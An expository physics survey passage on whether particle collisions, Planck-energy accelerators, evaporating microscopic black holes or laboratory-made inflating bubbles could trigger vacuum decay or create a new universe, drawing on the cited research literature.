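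Timing and beam intensity are further difficulties. A Higgs boson of 10⁹ GeV travels less than half a micrometre before it decays, so all the bosons would have to form within that distance of the target. Quantum mechanics also limits how tightly particles can pack into the beams that make the bosons. Present colliders are about 15 orders of magnitude below that limit, and even at the limit most encounters between particles would produce no Higgs boson. A thousand simultaneous bosons would therefore require far more than a thousand colliders. Strumia concludes that fundamental physics itself provides a substantial margin of safety.

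### Whether anyone could prepare the state

*Destroying the universe* argues that the converging wave is probably impossible to make, even with arbitrarily advanced technology. In the wave that Strumia simulated, each Higgs boson is spread over a spherical shell, all of which moves inward together. An ordinary collision makes a boson at one place, moving in a definite direction. Even if that boson heads for the centre, its state overlaps very little with the shell-shaped wave. Compensating with many more collisions would fill the area with failed muons and other debris, which would probably disrupt the wave.

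The experimenter could avoid the debris by preparing the muons themselves in matching shell-shaped states. Wherever one muon turned out to be on the shell, its partner would have to be at the same spot with the right momentum and phase. The essay calls even one such pair "completely fantastical", and a bubble would need about a thousand pairs at once.

This objection applies to the converging wave. The electron beams would let the Higgs wave grow at the target, so nobody would need to prepare each boson separately, but the strong fields around the beams would create unwanted particles from the vacuum here too. Some would weaken the fields, and top quarks would make the Higgs boson heavier. Strumia included both effects in his estimate and found that the wave could still grow, but he left out collisions, heating and some other possible reactions. Any of these might stop the wave's growth,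 because his simulation succeeded only narrowly. Nobody has yet shown that either method could work, or proved that every method must fail.

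## An accelerator that reaches the Planck energy

If Strumia is right, a collision between two particles barely speeds up the decay of the Higgs vacuum until its energy nears the Planck energy, 1.2 × 10¹⁹ GeV. In 2017 the LHC's two beams together carried a third of that energy, according to *Potential and Issues for Future Accelerators and Ultimate Colliders* (2018), but it was spread across about 6 × 10¹⁴ protons. A Planck collider would have to put the full Planck energy into two particles.

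### From the LHC to the Moon

A ring accelerator bends its beam with magnets, so the beam's energy depends on the strength of the magnets and the size of the ring. The formula is E = 0.3BR, where E is the beam energy in thousands of GeV, B is the magnetic field in tesla and R is the bending radius in kilometres. The LHC has a field of 8.3 tesla and a bending radius of 2.8 kilometres, which give 7,000 GeV per beam.

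CERN's proposed Future Circular Collider, a ring 91 kilometres around, would eventually collide protons at 100,000 GeV. According to *The Case for Space-Based Particle Colliders* (2026), a study completed in 2025 found no technical obstacle and priced the first stage, which would collide electrons and positrons, at 15.3 billion Swiss francs. Shiltsev (2023), in *Ultimate Colliders*, lists larger ideas, including a floating ring in the Gulf of Mexico (500,000 GeV) and a ring around the Earth imagined by Enrico Fermi (about 3 million GeV). Beacham and Zimmermann (2021), in *A very high energy hadron collider on the Moon*, sketch an 11,000-kilometre ring around the Moon that would reach 14 million GeV with 20-tesla magnets. They call it a stepping stone to a Planck-scale machine. Shiltsev estimates that the Moon ring would use on the order of 30 percent of the world's current energy production.

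Fermi's ring would be the first of these accelerators to produce collisions more energetic than any known collision between a cosmic ray and a proton at rest. Head-on collisions between cosmic rays in space reach about 6 × 10¹⁰ GeV, some 4,000 times the energy of even the lunar collider.

Synchrotron radiation, the light a charged particle gives off when its path bends, would limit the energy of a much larger ring. The energy lost per turn rises as the fourth power of the particle's energy and falls only in proportion to the radius. If a proton may lose at most all its energy in one turn, the highest possible energy grows only as the cube root of the radius. Shiltsev puts the limit at about 25 million GeV for a radius of 10 kilometres. By the same rule, matching the 6 × 10¹⁰ GeV of natural collisions would require a radius over 900 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

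Casher and Nussinov, in *Is the Planck Momentum Attainable?*, consider a ring the size of the observable universe and find a limit of 4 × 10¹³ GeV per proton. The standard formula for synchrotron radiation gives a limit of about 2 × 10¹⁴ GeV, still about 50,000 times below the Planck energy. A proton with the Planck energy would radiate it all away within about 10⁻¹⁴ of a turn.

### The length of a straight machine

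A straight accelerator avoids most of this loss. A particle of charge e that crosses a length L in an electric field F gains energy eFL, so the minimum length is the target energy divided by the product of e and the strongest usable field.

The strongest possible electric field is about 1.3 × 10¹⁸ volts per metre, because above this critical value empty space produces pairs of electrons and positrons, which drain the field. Physicists call this the breakdown of the vacuum, but it is unrelated to vacuum decay and leaves the vacuum unchanged. At the critical field, a particle would need to travel 9.3 million kilometres, or 13 times the radius of the Sun, to gain the Planck energy. *Colliders or Bust* (2022) notes that an accelerator this long would fit comfortably inside the solar system, and quotes a judgement from the 1990s that it is "not an inconceivable task for an advanced technological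 society".

Ordinary matter could not withstand that field. Lacki (2015), in *SETI at Planck Energy*, notes that atoms deform in magnetic fields of about 100,000 tesla, and that a machine limited to this field strength would be several thousand astronomical units (Earth–Sun distances) wide. This limit is too high for a straight machine, because an electric field of equivalent strength would strip the electrons from atoms. Casher and Nussinov set the limit for solid matter at about 10¹⁰ volts per metre, which plasma experiments already reach over short distances.

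| Accelerating field (volts per metre) | Length for 10¹⁰ GeV | Length for the Planck energy |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁸ (best conventional cavities today) | 100 million km | 13,000 light years |
| 10¹⁰ (Casher and Nussinov's limit for solid matter) | 1 million km | 130 light years |
| 3 × 10¹³ (Lacki's limit for atoms) | 330 km | 2,700 astronomical units |
| 1.3 × 10¹⁸ (critical field) | 8 m | 9.3 million km |

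These lengths include both arms, each of which supplies half the collision energy. At 10¹⁰ volts per metre, a machine 64 million kilometres long would match a head-on collision between two cosmic rays as energetic as the most energetic one recorded. That is less than half the distance from the Earth to the Sun, so a civilization could exceed the energy of every known natural collision with a machine built within its own planetary system.

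Beam loss is another difficulty, besides length. Plasma accelerators work in stages of perhaps 5 GeV each, and some of the beam escapes at every stage. Shiltsev calculates that each stage in a chain of 100,000 would have to pass on much more than 99.999 percent of the beam. A Planck collider would need 2.4 × 10¹⁸ stages, so each could lose no more than about one particle in 10¹⁸.

### Why energy is a larger problem than length

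Two particles with a combined energy equal to the Planck energy will usually miss or only graze each other. To concentrate all that energy at one point, they have to meet within an area of about 3.3 × 10⁻⁶⁵ square centimetres, the cross section at the Planck energy. The cross section for ordinary proton interactions at this energy is much larger, about 2 × 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres, so only one proton collision in about 6 × 10⁴⁰ would be a true Planck-scale event.

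Lacki assumes that each of the other collisions uses up a tenth of the energy involved. The Planck energy is 1.96 × 10⁹ joules, so the cost of one event is

0.1 × (1.96 × 10⁹ J) × (6 × 10⁴⁰) ≈ 1.2 × 10⁴⁹ J.

Dividing by the square of the speed of light gives the mass of about 70 Suns. A million years is 3.2 × 10¹³ seconds, so an experiment that produced one event in that time would need 3.8 × 10³⁵ watts, or a billion times the Sun's output. Particles that interact less would waste less:

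| Colliding particles | Energy per event, as a mass | Power needed for one event in a million years | Time per event with the Sun's output | Time per event with the output of 10 billion Suns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protons | 70 Suns | 10⁹ Suns | 10¹⁵ years | 100,000 years |
| Electrons | 50 Suns | 7 × 10⁸ Suns | 7 × 10¹⁴ years | 70,000 years |
| Photons | 230 Earths | 10,000 Suns | 10 billion years | 1 year |
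| Neutrinos | 6 percent of the Moon | 0.03 Suns | 35,000 years | 2 minutes |

Lacki rounds the neutrino figure to a tenth of the Moon. He treats all of these figures as minimums. A proton's quarks and gluons share its energy, so a collision between two of them would rarely reach the full Planck energy, and physicists would want thousands of events instead of one. The neutrino figure also does not include producing the beam. Electric fields cannot accelerate neutrinos, which have no charge, so the machine would have to accelerate other particles that decay into neutrinos. Pions, a common source of neutrinos, would travel about 72,000 light years at the Planck energy before decaying. Some particles that contain charm quarks would decay within a fraction of a light year, but they are harder to make.

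Producing an event takes much less energy at lower collision energies. The energy required is proportional to the cube of the collision energy, because the energy per particle rises in proportion to the collision energy while the target area shrinks as one over its square. At 10¹⁰ GeV, one proton event takes about 6 × 10²¹ joules, roughly the energy of the sunlight that reaches the Earth in ten hours. A civilization using the Sun's entire output could produce one event a year at about 10¹⁴ GeV. With the output of a galaxy of 10 billion Suns, it could produce one a year at about 3 × 10¹⁷ GeV. Both energies are far above those of any known natural collision.

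### Arguments that no such machine can work

Casher and Nussinov agree that relativity sets no maximum energy. They imagine 19 nested accelerators, each accelerating everything inside it enough to multiply a proton's energy by 11. A proton in the innermost machine would reach about 10²⁰ GeV. But every design they examined failed for practical reasons involving gravity, the strength of materials or the size of the universe.

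One of these reasons is that the accelerator's field could collapse into a black hole. Suppose a field of strength F fills a ball of radius R. The energy stored in the field is proportional to F²R³, while the energy that would turn the ball into a black hole is proportional to R. To avoid collapse, F times R must stay below a fixed value. The energy a particle can gain is proportional to F times R, so it is capped too, and making the machine larger or weakening the field does not raise the cap. For a particle with the charge of a proton, the limit is about 10¹⁸ GeV, or a twelfth of the Planck energy.

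Lacki replies that the field does not have to fill a ball. A tube one metre wide and 9.3 million kilometres long has nearly 10²⁰ times less volume than a ball whose diameter equals the tube's length, so it would store that much less energy at the same field strength. He acknowledges that this arrangement might be unstable. Particles with a larger charge would also raise the limit.

Casher and Nussinov object that nobody could keep the beam on course in a straight machine made of ordinary matter. The proton's electric field would create particles in the walls and slow the proton down unless the pipe were about 1,000 kilometres wide, and such a pipe would weigh as much as 20,000 Suns. A sideways wobble of more than about 10⁻⁹ centimetres would make the proton radiate away too much energy. Operators could not correct the wobble, because the proton moves so close to the speed of light that a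 warning sent ahead would arrive almost no sooner than the proton. Even over the whole length of the machine, a correcting device would have time to move less than 10⁻¹⁸ centimetres.

They also considered a gravitational accelerator proposed by the physicist William Unruh, in which a particle loops between moving black holes and gains energy at each pass. The particle would need about 54 passes, and each would multiply any error in its aim by at least ten. It would therefore have to start with a precision of about one part in 10⁵⁰, which quantum uncertainty rules out.

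Lacki answers their general conclusion by pointing to gamma-ray bursts, explosions that throw out matter at very nearly the speed of light. If the accelerator itself moves with such a flow, its particles have 100 to 1,000 times as much energy when seen from outside. That boost is too small to reach the Planck energy. By his account, radiation losses limit an accelerator at rest to about 10¹⁴ GeV, so a factor of 1,000 gives only 10¹⁷ GeV. He estimates that reaching the Planck energy would take flows with a factor above a million. Two such flows would also have to meet head-on, because particles moving together gain no collision energy from their shared motion. A compact machine with very strong magnetic fields would not avoid radiation losses. *Constraints on the Extremely High-Energy Cosmic Ray Accelerators from Classical Electrodynamics* finds that particles radiate too much in strong fields,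 and that some loss remains even when they follow smooth field lines.

One of Casher and Nussinov's arguments against moving the accelerator is mistaken. They calculate that even a rocket with an exhaust of pure light would need an initial mass of 10¹⁷ Suns to bring a 100-kilogram laboratory to ten times its rest energy. The standard relativistic rocket equation gives only about two tonnes. Such a rocket would still be extremely difficult to build, but the fuel requirement does not rule it out.

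Casher and Nussinov admit that they see no single principle behind all these failures, so their paper rules out particular designs without proving that every design must fail. They conjecture a general limit, which is about 10¹⁴ GeV for a proton. Even if this limit is correct, it would still allow an advanced civilization to reach a wide range of energies above those of any known natural collision.

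### What a Planck-scale collision could do to the vacuum

For the Higgs field alone, a Planck-scale collision still looks safe. Strumia's minimum for a critical bubble is 4π/|λ| quanta, where λ is the Higgs self-coupling. Even where λ is most negative, that is about 900 Higgs bosons, so the chance that two colliding particles make such a bubble is roughly exp(−900), or 10⁻³⁹¹.

Other fields might not offer the same protection. A Higgs bubble contains many quanta because the Higgs field interacts weakly with itself at high energies. If a field had a self-coupling of about 1, the same rule would give only 13 quanta, and the chance of starting a decay would be a few in a million per collision, or a few in a thousand over a thousand collisions. The argument for safety therefore depends heavily on weak coupling. These figures don't estimate the actual risk, because nobody knows whether such a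 field exists or whether it has a lower-energy vacuum to decay into.

String theory gives some reason to think that there are other vacuums. It requires extra dimensions of space, which must be curled up too small to see. A commonly quoted estimate is that they can curl up in 10⁵⁰⁰ ways, each a separate vacuum with its own particles and forces. In the best-known attempts to construct a vacuum like ours, that vacuum is metastable, because the extra dimensions could unroll into a state of lower energy. But string theory is unconfirmed, and even if these other vacuums exist, a collision might not be able to reach any of them. The barriers may be so high or so wide that even the Planck energy makes no practical difference.

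To calculate the risk, physicists would need to know which vacuum is ours, which others lie near it and what barriers separate them. They would also need a theory that works at the Planck energy. At lower energies they can treat quantum gravity as a series of corrections, each smaller than the last by a factor of about the square of the collision energy divided by the Planck energy. This factor is about 10⁻³⁰ at the LHC and 10⁻¹⁸ at the instability scale, so the first few corrections are enough. At the Planck energy it is 1, and the later corrections matter as much as the first. Casher and Nussinov note that the concept of space-time may itself break down there. The collision might also form a small black hole, which raises the separate question of whether black holes can catalyze vacuum decay.

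Small black holes, if any exist, should emit particles with energies close to the Planck energy in the last instant before they disappear, but astronomers have not yet observed this.

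## Making microscopic black holes

The particles a black hole emits in its last instant would show how gravity behaves at the Planck energy, so physicists in an advanced civilization might want to make small black holes and watch them evaporate. Its engineers might want them for power. A black hole of a million tonnes would be hundreds of times narrower than a proton and would give off more than 10¹⁶ watts for a decade or longer, at least several hundred times humanity's present energy use. Making it would require concentrating as much energy as the Sun radiates in a quarter of a second into that space. Two particles colliding at the Planck energy could make a black hole of only about 20 micrograms.

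A microscopic black hole would be dangerous even far from any planet it might swallow if it could catalyze vacuum decay. In 2014 three physicists calculated that small black holes would do so very effectively, but most later calculations contradict this result.

### How a black hole could help a bubble form

*Black holes as bubble nucleation sites* (Gregory, Moss and Withers, 2014) recalculates the decay rate for Coleman and De Luccia's thin-walled bubble with a black hole at its centre. The calculation is for a vacuum of positive energy that decays into one of zero energy. *Gravity and the stability of the Higgs vacuum* (Burda, Gregory and Moss, 2015) gives two reasons why a black hole can make decay easier. The hole distorts the space around it, which changes the balance between a bubble's surface and its volume, so a smaller bubble that takes less energy to form can grow. The hole can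 also lose mass as the bubble forms, and that mass supplies part of the wall's energy.

Decay is fastest around a hole of a certain critical mass, and slows as the hole gets lighter or heavier than that. Around a large enough hole, bubbles form less readily than in empty space. If the hole is below the critical mass, the bubble replaces it entirely. If it is above, a hole with a smaller horizon remains inside the bubble.

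For the Higgs field, the critical mass is usually below the Planck mass, so any hole that physicists know how to describe is above it. The decay rate still contains a factor exp(−B), and B is now the area that the horizon loses, divided by 4G. A hole of mass M has a horizon of area 16πG²M², in units where ħ and the speed of light equal 1. If it gives up a small energy E to the bubble, then

B = 4πG[M² − (M − E)²] ≈ 8πGME = E/T,

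where T = 1/(8πGM) is the temperature of the hole's Hawking radiation. The factor exp(−B) is then exp(−E/T), as for ordinary heat. A smaller hole is hotter, so according to this formula it makes decay much easier.

Burda and colleagues put B for the Higgs field at between about 1,000 and 1,000,000 without a black hole. It could drop to between 1 and 100 with a black hole near the critical mass. Their thin-wall calculation worked only for a small range of Higgs potentials that included very large corrections from quantum gravity. In *The fate of the Higgs vacuum*, Burda, Gregory and Moss (2016) dropped the thin-wall assumption and solved for the bubble's shape by computer. They reported rapid decay for a wide range of potentials, including the Standard Model potential without quantum-gravity corrections.

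### What this would mean for any evaporating hole

Small holes evaporate quickly, so it matters which process happens first. In their 2015 paper, Burda and colleagues estimate the rate of vacuum decay divided by the rate of evaporation as

44(M/m)²√B exp(−B),

where m is about 4.3 micrograms. For a hole of 0.43 grams, vacuum decay comes first if B is below about 28. Such a hole would otherwise evaporate in less than 10⁻²⁶ seconds.

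Every evaporating hole passes through this range of masses, however heavy it was at the start. If the claim is right and the Higgs vacuum is metastable, one hole that evaporates completely could destroy everything in its future light cone. The million-tonne power source would be safe only while it stayed heavy, so its operators would have to keep feeding it or drop it into a much larger black hole. Primordial black holes, which may have formed from unusually dense regions of the early universe, would be just as dangerous as they finished evaporating.

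The claim is less informative about holes made by colliding particles. The calculation is reliable only for holes much heavier than m, and the 20-microgram hole from a Planck-energy collision is only about five times m. According to *Vacuum metastability with black holes* (2015), a shrinking hole would trigger decay when its mass reached 10 to 100 times the Planck mass. If space has extra dimensions, ordinary colliders could make much lighter holes. Burda and colleagues estimate that these would be less risky because they would evaporate faster, but would still be dangerous for some versions of the Higgs potential. For the LHC, they rely on the cosmic-ray argument.

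### Whether the hole's heat is enough

The formula B = E/T describes a hole inside a bath of radiation at the hole's own temperature (the Hartle–Hawking state). A small hole in space today would instead radiate into cold, nearly empty surroundings (the Unruh state). The critics mainly object that the first state is a poor guide to the second.

Strumia (2022), in *Black holes don't source fast Higgs vacuum decay*, adds that earlier work left out the extra mass the Higgs boson gains in hot surroundings. With that mass included, the temperature cancels out of E/T, as it does in a collider's fireball, and leaves an exponent proportional to 1/|λ|, where λ is the Higgs self-coupling. Strumia concludes that decay around a black hole is negligibly slow in either state. His argument is about the Higgs field itself, whereas the later calculations all use simpler fields.

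A smaller black hole is hotter, but a rough estimate shows that the extra heat does little to help it start vacuum decay. Near the horizon, Hawking radiation makes the field fluctuate by an amount proportional to the temperature T, and the fluctuations fall off as 1/r with distance r. The horizon's radius is 1/(4πT), so at distance r the fluctuations are proportional to T × 1/(4πTr), and the temperature cancels. For any hole much smaller than r, they come to a few hundredths of 1/r. A Higgs bubble of radius r needs a field of at least about 1/(r√|λ|), which is 8.5/r if λ is −0.0138, its lowest value. That is a few hundred times more than the hole's radiation provides.

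*Black hole induced false vacuum decay from first principles* (Shkerin and Sibiryakov, 2021) tested the objection in a simplified model with one dimension of space. According to *False vacuum decay catalyzed by black hole in a heat bath* (Hu, Kamada and Shkerin, 2026), the result was that the two states can have very different lifetimes, and that decay around a hole in cold surroundings can remain exponentially suppressed at every temperature. Shkerin and Sibiryakov's second paper, *Black hole induced false vacuum decay* (2021), added a barrier that reflects some of the radiation, like the one around a real hole. Hu and colleagues say this barrier has a crucial effect on the decay rate. But radiation cannot spread out in one dimension, so the model leaves out how it weakens with distance.

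Rossi (2025), in *Vacuum Decay around Black Holes formed from Collapse*, worked in three dimensions and followed the black hole from its formation. As the horizon forms, gravity removes almost every trace of what happened inside the collapsing star, and only one value of the bubble's energy remains possible, whatever the hole's temperature. The exponent that suppresses decay never falls below 0.87 of its value in empty space. It reaches that minimum when the hole's radius is about a quarter of the bubble's, and returns to the empty-space value as the hole shrinks further. If the same ratio applied to the Higgs field, a suppression of 10⁻⁸²⁶ would become about 10⁻⁷¹⁹. But Rossi assumed thin bubble walls and left the thick-walled Higgs case open.

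Geller and Telem (2026), in *Dissipative Losses In Black Hole-Induced Vacuum Decay*, asked what happens to bubbles that the Hawking radiation itself produces. A very hot hole could throw out bubble walls so fast that they seem to have enough energy to cross the barrier without tunnelling. In their simulations, these walls quickly lose energy by sending out waves in the field. The energy that remains is at most proportional to the cube of the hole's radius, so the smallest holes help least. In the best case, the exponent is

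(128/81)(4δ/R)^(1/3)

times its value in empty space, where δ is the thickness of the wall and R is the radius at which a bubble would appear in empty space. If δ is a thousandth of R, the factor is 0.25.

This effect is much larger than the one Rossi found for the same kind of bubble, so the strength of catalysis is still uncertain. In both calculations, the decay is still exponentially suppressed. A thinner wall lowers Geller and Telem's factor but raises the empty-space exponent by more. Geller and Telem acknowledge that they have not ruled out other ways for a black hole to produce bubbles.

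*False vacuum decay around black holes* (Gazizov, Gorbunov and Levkov, 2026) avoids the thin-wall assumption by solving the field equations numerically in three dimensions. In empty space, the exponent suppressing decay is 91/g², where g measures how strongly the field interacts with itself. A black hole lowers the exponent to a minimum of 48/g², but for still smaller holes it rises again, towards a value between 52/g² and 65/g². With g² = 0.05, for example, the suppression factor is about 10⁻⁷⁹⁰ in empty space and 10⁻⁴¹⁷ at the minimum.

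They also put the hole in a bath at its own temperature. The suppression then kept falling as the hole became smaller and hotter, but nearly all of that fall came from the heat of the bath. In cold surroundings, the energy density of the Hawking radiation falls with the square of the distance from the hole, so the radiation is less likely to produce a bubble. Gazizov and colleagues think the same is most likely true of the Higgs field, but they did not calculate that case.

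| Calculation | Field | Dimensions of space | Bubble wall | Lowest exponent compared with empty space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shkerin and Sibiryakov | Simplified | 1 | Thick | Suppression can survive at every temperature |
| Strumia | Higgs | 3 | Thick | Still proportional to 1/\|λ\| |
| Rossi | Simplified | 3 | Thin | 0.87 |
| Geller and Telem | Two simplified fields | 3 | Thin | 0.25 if the wall is a thousandth of the radius |
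| Gazizov and colleagues | Simplified | 3 | Thick | 0.53 |

Most of these physicists accept that a black hole can speed up decay somewhat, and *Effects of Early-Universe Inhomogeneity on Bubble Formation* (2025) also finds this effect for holes of up to about 18,000 tonnes. The physicists disagree about whether decay remains exponentially suppressed. The evidence now favours the critics, because the contrary result depends on surroundings that a real hole would not have.

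The calculations with simplified fields ignore the bubble's effect on the hole. That is reasonable for a heavy hole but not near the Planck mass, which every evaporating hole eventually reaches. The suppression of decay depends on weak coupling, as it does in a Planck-scale collision, so it might not hold for an undiscovered field that interacts strongly with itself.

### Primordial black holes as a natural test

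A primordial black hole that started with somewhat less than 10¹⁵ grams would have finished evaporating by now. According to general relativity, black holes differ only in mass, charge and spin, so a natural hole that has shrunk to one gram is the same as a manufactured one-gram hole with the same charge and spin. This makes natural holes a closer precedent for manufactured ones than cosmic rays are for a very large collider.

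Detecting the final burst of such a hole would be very reassuring. A hole releases about 10²³ joules in its last second, less than the Sun gives off in a thousandth of a second, so telescopes could see the burst only if it were nearby by astronomical standards. Unless we were extraordinarily close to a very rare event, many more holes would have evaporated farther away in our past light cone without starting a bubble that reached us. The observer selection effect would not remove this evidence, because if most evaporations were fatal, very few observers would live to record one.

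A detection would not show whether the holes were harmless because the Higgs vacuum is stable or because it is metastable but its decay is hard to catalyze. A civilization letting its own holes evaporate in cold space would not need to know which. Holes that evaporated soon after the Big Bang would be a weaker precedent, because hot gas surrounded them. Hu and colleagues study a hole in surroundings of a different temperature, but again in one dimension. Sun and Bian (2026), in *Vacuum Decay and Baryogenesis Associated with Primordial Black Holes at Finite Temperature*, find that holes cooler than the gas could have helped the Higgs field reach its present value, which is a different transition from the decay of today's vacuum.

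Failing to find a burst would tell us much less, because astronomers would see none whether evaporating holes are harmless but rare, or deadly but none has ever finished evaporating in our past light cone. *Vacuum metastability with black holes* similarly infers from our survival that either the Higgs potential is outside the dangerous range or the observable universe contains no primordial black holes. Nobody knows whether the early universe was uneven enough to make them. Some physicists have used the absence of vacuum decay to limit how many formed, but Rossi argues that those limits need reassessing because small holes speed up decay much less than earlier work suggested.

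## Creating a universe in the laboratory

Since the 1980s, physicists have discussed whether somebody could make a tiny region of high-energy vacuum that inflates into a new universe. Such a region would have more energy than the space around it, so it would behave very differently from a bubble produced by vacuum decay. The only visible trace of the experiment could be a small black hole.

### How a few kilograms could become a universe

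The proposal relies on inflation. Under the older Big Bang theory, assembling the visible universe as it was one second after the Big Bang would require about 10³² times the mass of the Sun. Guth writes in *Can A Man-Made Universe Be Achieved by Quantum Tunneling* that with inflation, about 10 kilograms might be enough.

This is possible because a false vacuum keeps the same density ρ as it expands, since ρ depends only on the value of the field. Pulling out a piston to enlarge a chamber of false vacuum by a volume ΔV creates new energy ρc²ΔV. The work done on the piston must supply this energy, so the false vacuum must have a negative pressure, p = −ρc². In general relativity, gravity slows expansion in proportion to ρ + 3p/c². For a false vacuum this equals −2ρ, so gravity speeds the expansion up, and the region grows exponentially.

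The region has to be large enough to start with. Its radius must be at least R = c√(3/(8πGρ)), the distance at which the expansion carries things away from the centre at the speed of light. The mass inside that radius is (4/3)πR³ρ. A denser false vacuum needs a smaller region and less mass in total:

| Energy scale of the false vacuum (GeV) | Density (grams per cubic centimetre) | Smallest radius (metres) | Mass | Same energy as TNT |
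|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 2 × 10⁷³ | 8 × 10⁻²⁶ | 56 kilograms | 1.2 billion tonnes |
| 10¹⁶ | 2 × 10⁸¹ | 8 × 10⁻³⁰ | 5.6 grams | 120,000 tonnes |
| 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10⁸⁹ | 8 × 10⁻³⁴ | 0.6 milligrams | 12 tonnes |
| 1.2 × 10¹⁹ (Planck energy) | 5 × 10⁹³ | 6 × 10⁻³⁶ | 4 micrograms | 80 kilograms |

The first row is for a scale typical of grand unified theories, which merge three of the fundamental forces. Mass estimates for this scale vary with rounding. Guth gives about 10 kilograms, and Linde's *Hard Art of the Universe Creation* gives about 100. The energy in 56 kilograms of matter equals only about three days of humanity's present energy use. Concentrating that energy is far harder than supplying it, because the density is about 10⁵⁹ times that of an atomic nucleus. In the last row, the radius is smaller than the length at which quantum gravity should dominate, so its figures are only a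 rough guide.

### Where the new space goes

In vacuum decay, the energy released inside a bubble pays for its wall. Here the inside costs energy as well. If ΔV now stands for the extra energy per unit volume inside, the energy of a bubble of radius R is

E(R) = 4πR²σ + (4/3)πR³ΔV,

where σ is again the wall tension. Both terms rise with R, so there is no critical radius, and a bubble of any size lowers its energy by shrinking. With σ = 3 and ΔV = 2, a bubble of radius 6 had an energy of −452 in vacuum decay. Here it has 3,167.

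This formula leaves out gravity. With gravity, the region can grow without taking any of our space. Guth compares our space to a flat sheet and the false vacuum to a balloon swelling beneath it, attached by a narrow neck. The force on the wall still points towards the false vacuum, but on the balloon's side of the neck, circles around the balloon get larger in that direction, so the wall grows as it moves away from us. The neck then closes and the balloon separates. From outside, the region looks like a black hole. Its mass does not increase, however large the new universe becomes, because the negative energy of gravity inside balances the energy of the new matter.

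Brady, Baumgarte and Clough (2026), in *Starting inflation in asymptotically flat spacetimes*, simulated the process without assuming a thin wall. They placed a patch of high-energy field in a space that is flat and empty far away. Only patches with a radius of more than about 2.5 times the R in the table inflated. In one large patch, a neck formed almost at once and began to pinch off. The smallest patches collapsed into black holes. However, all these simulations started with the patch already expanding. Brady and colleagues know of no basic principle that would make a patch start out expanding, and one that starts by contracting does not inflate.

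### The initial singularity

The main obstacle is starting that expansion. In *An Obstacle to Creating a Universe in the Laboratory* (1987), Edward Farhi and Guth proved that any spherical bubble of false vacuum that outgrows a critical size must have come from an initial singularity, a place where the known laws of physics break down. Roger Penrose had shown that matter collapsing fast enough must have a singularity in its future. The proof applies his theorem in reverse to show that a region expanding fast enough must have had one in its past. The Big Bang may have begun with a singularity, but Guth points out that none seem to be available today.

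The proof has two gaps. Farhi and Guth could not extend it to non-spherical bubbles, although Guth suspects that this reflects the limits of their method. The proof also assumes the null energy condition (roughly, that a light ray never passes through negative energy). Nearly all classical theories of matter obey this condition, but quantum fields can violate it.

### Tunnelling to a larger bubble

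Quantum mechanics offers a way around the proof. A bubble with less than the critical mass can start small without a singularity, but it grows to a maximum size and then collapses. The equations also allow a much larger bubble of the same mass, which would expand forever. In *Is it possible to create a universe in the laboratory* (1990), Farhi, Guth and Jemal Guven proposed that the small bubble could tunnel through the energy barrier and become the large one. *Dynamics of false vacuum bubbles* (2009) describes the result as the beginning of the small bubble's history, which somebody could build, followed by the end of the large bubble's history, which nobody could build.

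Their calculation had a technical flaw. The standard method needs a smooth geometry connecting the two bubbles, and they found none. They instead defined a looser object and conjectured that the method still works with it. Willy Fischler, Daniel Morgan and Joseph Polchinski then got the same answer by a different method without this flaw, according to Guth.

The probability of tunnelling is roughly exp(−B). Guth estimates that B is about 1/(Gχ²), where χ is the rate of exponential expansion and ħ and the speed of light equal 1. B is then about 3 × 10¹⁹ at 10¹⁴ GeV, about 2,600 at 10¹⁸ GeV, and less than 1 at the Planck energy. Guth regards the probability at 10¹⁴ GeV as equivalent to zero for a laboratory, but thinks the process might be possible near the Planck energy. According to *Solitons as Key Parts to Produce a Universe in the Laboratory*, a lighter bubble could also produce a universe,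 but it would be less likely to tunnel.

Other physicists doubt that the small bubble would survive long enough to tunnel. *Dynamics and instability of false vacuum bubbles* finds that slight irregularities in an expanding bubble grow. A bubble that starts small enough would be badly misshapen before it could tunnel, and nobody knows whether it could tunnel in that state. Another objection is that the process would destroy information, which quantum mechanics forbids. *Quantum Transitions Between Minkowski and de Sitter Spacetimes* (2019) argues that the method of Fischler and his colleagues follows the ordinary rules of quantum mechanics and so should avoid this problem.

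### Heat and magnetic monopoles

Linde raises a more practical difficulty. The only known way to make the small bubble is to heat a region until its field changes state, but in realistic models the heat then has much more energy than the false vacuum, and the bubble behaves differently from the one in the calculation. He therefore estimated how often random fluctuations in hot matter would produce a region large enough to inflate. For a field with self-coupling λ, the probability is at most about

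exp(−π²/λ^(3/4)),

give or take a factor of order one in the exponent. If λ is 1, this is about 1 in 20,000. If λ is 0.1, it is about 10⁻²⁴. Guth notes that in a simple model, λ has to be about 10⁻¹² to explain how smooth our universe is, which would make the chance about 1 in 10^(4 × 10⁹). A maker could use a different, more strongly coupled field if one exists. Even so, Linde concludes that the chance is worth considering only at temperatures approaching the Planck energy.

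*The universe out of a monopole in the laboratory?* (Sakai, Nakao and colleagues, 2006) starts with a magnetic monopole, a hypothetical particle with a single magnetic pole and a core of false vacuum, which would not collapse while the experimenter waited. In the paper's model, a monopole can be stable at one mass and inflate at a mass 10 percent higher. An experimenter could add the mass by surrounding the monopole with a spherical shell of field energy and letting the shell fall in. At masses in between, a stable monopole could tunnel to an inflating one, but this is likely only if the false vacuum's density is close to the Planck density.

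The falling shell is consistent with Farhi and Guth's theorem because the new universe still has a singularity in its past. That singularity, however, lies in the experimenter's future, inside the black hole that forms. Sakai and colleagues acknowledge that this part of a black hole may be unstable, so the solution might break down there. The proposal also requires a monopole, and nobody has detected one.

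*Consistent NEC-violation* (2013) instead proposes violating the null energy condition with a hypothetical Galileon field. Inside a large sphere, the field's energy density can rise from almost zero until the sphere becomes a new universe. *The Null Energy Condition and its violation* (2014) explains that the simplest version fails because the field is unstable between the sphere and the empty space outside. A modified version avoids the instability, but there is no evidence that such a field exists.

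New universes may have formed naturally. *Cosmological Consequences of Domain Walls Biased by Quantum Gravity* (2025) calculates the conditions under which sheets of field energy in the early universe would have produced at least one within our past light cone. *Can we live in a baby universe* (2025) calculates the chance that ours began similarly, in a region where the vacuum changed late. If either process happened, it would be a natural precedent for the experiment, but both depend on unconfirmed physics.

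### Where danger could remain

One worry is that the new region would expand into our space, contrary to theorists' predictions. Conservation of energy makes this very unlikely. At an energy scale of 10¹⁴ GeV, filling one cubic centimetre of our space with false vacuum would take the mass-energy of 10⁴⁰ Suns, and the experiment would have only that of some tens of kilograms.

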